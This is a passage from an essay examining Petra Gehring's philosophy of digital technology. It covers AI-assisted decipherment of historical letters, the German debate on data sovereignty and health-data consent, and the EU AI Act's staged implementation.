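Both examples support Gehring more than they count against her. Aristotle had his question before he had his collection, and the question of who wrote *On Liberty* is older than the computer, since Mill himself had credited his wife with a share in it. The telescope is a better example against her. Nobody had asked how many moons Jupiter has until Galileo saw some in 1610, and a rule that the question must come first would have delayed his discovery. The Mill case raises a different difficulty for Gehring. She wants to escape the practice of assigning texts to individuals, but the software did this with the passages of a jointly written text, and a woman got credit for her work as a result.

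### The cipher test

Historical ciphers are a good test of the proposal because Gehring could not have had them in mind in 2024. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how AI lets non-specialists read sources that previously only scholars and dedicated hobbyists could tackle. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan of an 1809 military letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours, tasks normally done by different specialists.

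In one respect this fits an auxiliary role perfectly. Reading old scripts is a textbook auxiliary science, and the question of what the letter says had been waiting for 217 years. Scholars can also check the answer without trusting the machine. In 1949 Claude Shannon worked out how long an enciphered text must be before only one sensible solution is likely to remain:

$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

Here $H(K)$ is the number of bits needed to pick one key out of all possible keys, and $D$ is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. If every letter stands for another letter, there are $26!$ keys, so $H(K)$ is about 88 bits. English has a redundancy of roughly 3.2 bits per letter, so $U$ is about 28 letters. A key of this kind that turns 300 letters into fluent prose is almost certainly right. Codes with separate numbers for names and whole words need much more text, and the meaning of a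 number that occurs only once can only be guessed from context.

The only way to check an AI summary of a philosophical treatise is to read the treatise. This is a better reason for declining a summarising assistant than Gehring's own, which is that she doesn't need one.

Gehring's warning about test users is less convincing. Nobody built GPT-6 Astra for historians, and if Church chose the letter to see what the model could do, he started from the tool, not the question. But a historian of Napoleon's campaigns can still use the result. The team in BBC Mundo's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026), where cryptologists and linguists use AI on thousands of enciphered documents, comes closer to Gehring's order of question first, then tool. Yet Gramelsberger has a point here, because once thousands of such letters are readable, historians can also ask which governments were reading each other's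 mail, and how often, which few would have tried to answer from a handful of letters.

The model also did the work of the auxiliary scientists. A university may stop teaching old handwriting on the grounds that AI has made the course unnecessary, but it would then have nobody to judge the doubtful readings.

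## Data sovereignty and the room for political choice

From November 2020 to December 2021, Gehring and Steffen Augsberg, a professor of public law in Gießen, led a ZEVEDI project group on "data sovereignty" (Datensouveränität) that included eight other researchers. The term was already popular in German ministries, though its meaning was unsettled, and it is the kind of political word that Gehring's essays usually analyse critically. ZEVEDI's *Data Sovereignty*, the project's web page, lists Augsberg as spokesperson and Gehring as deputy, while the book that followed describes them as joint leaders.

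In their introduction to *Datensouveränität*, Augsberg and Gehring (2022) treat the term's vagueness as an opportunity. They write that people who argue over a new concept are negotiating a piece of the future. They don't want "sovereignty" to mean total control over one's data, which they also consider illusory. Someone who knowingly gives data away can still exercise sovereignty. They object that people can usually only say yes or no, when they should also be able to attach conditions, alone or through cooperatives.

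The two editors also warn against accepting the "narrative" of the end of privacy with a shrug, and against thinking that legal claims are obsolete because the internet is global. This is an argument against technological determinism, although they don't use the term.

### Protection or use

The legal right behind the dispute is informational self-determination, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court established in 1983 in a judgment on the national census. The court found that under automatic processing there is no longer any trivial data. People can understand the right as control, meaning that others need their permission to use data about them, or as active use, meaning that they may use their own data for research, for a cause or to earn money.

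Gehring's own chapter traces how the two readings came into conflict. In 2014 a lawyer named Seidel, who led projects at the Fraunhofer research organisation, called for a property-like right to one's own data. In 2016 the federal economics ministry announced that the "digital transformation of society" required a paradigm shift, and that avoiding data collection could no longer be the guiding principle. The ministry thus presented digitalisation as something that makes demands. Gehring doesn't comment on that wording, but she notes that the term "data protection" is missing from the passage. Security and sovereignty have taken its place, so that at best individuals now have to protect themselves.

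The data protection authorities answered in 2017 that "data sovereignty" was a slogan for turning data into a purely economic quantity. They said it could supplement informational self-determination but never replace it. The authorities also had a stake in the dispute, since their powers come from the law that the ministry wanted to loosen.

Gehring takes neither side. She says existing data protection is too meticulous about small things, too lax about large ones, and limited to the click with which people consent yet again. Many people, she writes, experience digital spaces as anarchic and want the law to be enforced in the first place. If a company ignores a plain "no", it's hard to see why it would respect "yes, but only for cancer research". Conditions are harder to enforce than refusals, because somebody has to follow the data to each new user.

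The economists Wolfgang Kerber and Karsten Zolna also point out in their chapter that companies know far more than consumers about what happens to the data, and that consumers make systematic mistakes even when they are informed. A cooperative with a lawyer and a technician could help with both problems, while an individual right to set conditions would help much less. This is a good reason to take the editors' interest in cooperatives seriously.

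### Data, digital and technological sovereignty

Gehring's main proposal in the chapter is to distinguish data sovereignty from digital sovereignty, because the terms have different histories and raise different questions.

Data sovereignty concerns a person and the data about them. Digital sovereignty now mostly refers to whether a state or an economy can act independently, but it originally referred to individual skill. A joint IT council of Germany's federal and state governments used it that way in 2013. Gehring says that digital sovereignty in this sense resembles a learning objective. The council also complained that the population was lagging behind the rapid development of digital media, which is a determinist complaint. By 2019 the federal government's Data Ethics Commission was using the term for the independence of Germany and Europe.

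Technological sovereignty is narrower and concerns command of particular key technologies. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for European Commission president, said it might be too late to copy the "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) but not too late to achieve technological sovereignty in some critical areas.

The federal government's 2021 data strategy uses "sovereign" and "sovereignty" 33 times and, as Gehring shows, mixes up their meanings, for instance by treating the problem of switching between cloud companies as one of data sovereignty. The confusion matters in practice because a state could run every data centre on its territory and still give patients no say over their records, or give them a very strong say while an American company stores the files.

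### A patient's record

Suppose a university hospital asks a patient to release her record for a study of complications after surgery. Augsberg discussed such cases as a guest on *Digitalgespräch*. According to the notes in ZEVEDI's *From data protection to data sovereignty* (2022), patients who want to "donate" data cannot attach conditions if their only choices are to protect the data or give them away. The table shows what each party would decide under each reading.

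| | Patient | Clinic | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Whether to agree, and whether to withdraw later | Whether the study is worth the effort of asking | When research may go ahead without consent |
| **Active use: donation** | Conditions, such as "no insurers" | Whether to accept conditions it must then keep track of | Whether the conditions bind later users |
| **Active use: sale** | A price | Whether to pay, or to claim a share for its own work on the record | Whether anyone may sell health data |
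| **Digital sovereignty** | Nothing, except as a voter | Which company stores the record | Which suppliers clinics may use |

The row on sale is the most doubtful, because a genome also describes the patient's siblings, who get no share of the price and no veto. The German Ethics Council, of which Augsberg was a member, avoided the property model in its opinion on health data. Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) summarises the council's idea of data sovereignty as shaping informational freedom in a way that suits the risks and opportunities.

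According to slides published by TMF (2023), an association for medical research, researchers in the EU may use patient data only with informed consent or under a law that permits it in the public interest. Such a law restricts the patient's autonomy, and requiring consent can bias the study. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients had complications, and that 40% of them agree to take part, compared with 80% of the others. The researchers would then get 120 records with complications and 560 without, and would find a complication rate of 18% instead of the true 30%.

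Hospitals have tried to reduce the problem with "broad consent", which covers research that nobody has planned yet. The legal scholar Jürgen Kühling (2023) pointed out that German regulators had approved this for the university hospitals, while the European Data Protection Board urged restraint. He also argued that regulators shouldn't paternalistically forbid altruistic data donations, and cited data sovereignty in support. He thus uses the term to make access to data easier, as the data protection authorities had feared, though the patient in his example does want to donate.

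Legislators have since moved further. In *Gesundheitsdatenforschung und Datenschutz* (2024), the lawyer Kristina Schreiber presents Germany's Health Data Use Act and the European Health Data Space as two successive steps. Under certain conditions, the German act lets clinics do research on their own patients' records without asking them. The European regulation will allow patients' data to be reused unless they object. The hospital's computers are the same whether the law requires it to ask patients first or lets them object later. Parliaments chose between these rules, and their choice probably affects more patients than any clause patients could negotiate themselves.

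### Whether "sovereignty" is also a narrative

The claim that Europe has become dependent and must become digitally sovereign is itself a narrative, and it can make paying for a European cloud look necessary. Kerber and Zolna note that economists have long objected to such demands, because countries that insist on self-sufficiency give up the gains from trade.

Gehring acknowledges that the word has pathos, and writes that hopes for digital democracy get caught and tangled in it as in a dreamcatcher. But she defends it against Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel, who suspect that digital sovereignty helps states extend their control. Pohle had also found, in a 2020 paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, that the concept was prominent but had no clear definition. Gehring replies that Pohle and Thiel rely too heavily on American debates about a free internet, where the sovereign is understood as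 a government that should stay out. She thinks a European public is more likely to hear "popular sovereignty" and to want some say in digital change.

Gehring ends the chapter by arguing that if people get the impression that digitalisation is becoming a kind of fate ("Schicksal") because nobody has provided for democratic action, they will notice that mere protection is not self-determination. She treats this sense of fate as a political failure that elected governments could do something about.

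Her evidence for what the public wants is thin. The long quotations in her chapter of Augsberg and Gehring's volume come from ministries, commissions, politicians and scholars. They show how officials used the word, but not what citizens understood by it. A survey asking people whether they would prefer stricter enforcement or more rights of their own would have been more useful here than another strategy paper.

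In *Was heißt digitale Souveränität?*, Glasze, Odzuck and Staples (2022) answer the question about narrative more directly. They consider using the word "sovereignty" to be a political act, and call sovereignty a double-edged sword because people have used it both to demand self-determination and to justify absolute rule. They therefore ask what people use the word to do, rather than look for its core meaning. This is close to what one would expect from Gehring, but she disliked their book.

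In a review in *Soziologische Revue*, Gehring (2024) complains that the volume examines neither how the word "sovereignty" is used in quoted arguments nor real strategies and conflicts in digital policy. The editors describe sovereignty as a "productive myth", and she suspects them of using this description to justify counting almost anything as part of the subject. She asks at what point this stops being scholarship and becomes merely wanting to join in ("Mitredenwollen").

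The question is fair, but it could also be asked of her. Two years earlier she had co-signed an introduction that praised ambiguity as an opportunity and said the concept was no passing fashion. Her own chapter avoids the criticism because it quotes its documents closely and draws a distinction that others can use. Her review also doesn't mention that it covers a direct competitor to her own book.

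The word "sovereignty" is still as flexible as ever. One issue of FIfF-Kommunikation (2026), a magazine for politically engaged computer scientists, has articles on digital sovereignty by an open-source lobbyist, by Munich's chief digital officer and by a campaigner who wants it without generative AI. But the word differs from "Digitalisierung" in one important way, because anyone who calls for sovereignty has to say who should be sovereign and can then expect an argument about it.

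### Regulating "almost a buzzword"

The EU's AI Act tests whether legislators can govern something as vaguely defined as AI. Domenik Wendt, a law professor in Frankfurt, discussed it on *Digitalgespräch* in March 2024 and again on November 18, 2025. ZEVEDI's summary of the second episode, *The Execution of the AI Act* (2025), says he explained which rules already applied and how companies and public authorities were preparing for the rest. He and the hosts also discussed why the Act leaves more room for innovation than some people fear. The summary attributes no view on this to Gehring.

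In the transcript of the first episode, ZEVEDI's *Der AI Act der EU* (2024), Gehring herself says that AI is a very broad label, covering everything from robotics to text generation, and that it is brave to apply a law to what is almost a buzzword. Wendt agrees, but thinks legislators sometimes have to tackle things they can't fully master. He says they also narrowed the definition during the negotiations, so that an AI system must have a certain autonomy and simple if-then programs are excluded. This answers part of Gehring's worry, because a parliament can settle on a definition for its own purposes and change it later, even if philosophers never find a basic concept that unites AI.

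Most of Gehring's other questions in the episode are about who took part. She asks whether business, science or politics had dominated the expert groups that prepared the Act. Wendt thinks the mixture was quite good, though members had told him and his colleagues that such groups never work entirely free of political expectations. In an October 2025 episode on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, she asks whether any company would join one that offered no support for innovation, according to a ZEVEDI transcript.

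The Act applies in stages. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the chapter that covers large language models took effect in summer 2025, and Germany missed the August 2, 2025, deadline for naming its supervisory authorities because its government collapsed. Many of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to follow on August 2, 2026. But on November 19, 2025, the day after Wendt's second appearance, the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027. The original timetable is therefore not enough to establish that these duties were in force in late 2026.

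### Laws that come late

The delays support a serious objection to Gehring's confidence in politics, that companies have usually built the systems before legislators regulated them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of generative AI. Wendt recalls that OpenAI released GPT-4 the night before a conference at his university in March 2023, and that it dominated the conference. Negotiators had to add rules for such models to a draft that had deliberately regulated uses rather than technologies. They reached a deal in December 2023, after about 38 hours of talks and before anyone had a complete text.

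A law that regulates how a technology is used can still work if it is passed after the technology exists. Wendt mentions software that claims to recognise employees' emotions. The first draft of the law classed it as high-risk, and the final version bans it at work, which can protect employees even though the product already existed.

Lock-in is harder to undo, but a law can make it cheaper to change supplier. If suppliers had to hand over data in a usable format, the university in the chatbot example might pay €350,000 to switch instead of €600,000, and would recover that cost in three and a half years instead of six. The objection is strongest for data that companies have already copied and used to train a model, because legislators can do far less about it.

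### The state as patron

One may also doubt whether a centre funded by a government can question how that government poses the problem. In June 2022 Hesse's digital minister, whose department funds ZEVEDI, organised an event in Brussels where Augsberg and Gehring gave talks on data sovereignty as a "guiding paradigm" for European data use. Their introduction had also called the concept a paradigm. Even without any pressure, a group that a state pays to clarify "data sovereignty" will naturally ask how people can use data well, and may spend less time asking whether an authority needs the data at all.

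The texts are more independent than this suggests. Gehring ridicules the definitions in the federal data strategy as circular and practically interchangeable. The editors end their introduction by asking how sovereign anyone can be if society commits itself entirely to ever more digitality. The group also did a follow-up project with Hesse's data protection commissioner, whose office belongs to the camp that had attacked the word.

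However, Gehring criticises the federal government most sharply, and neither she nor the joint introduction examines Hesse's own digital policy. The objection would be much weaker if a ZEVEDI group advised Hesse to keep some public service on paper and Hesse continued to fund ZEVEDI.
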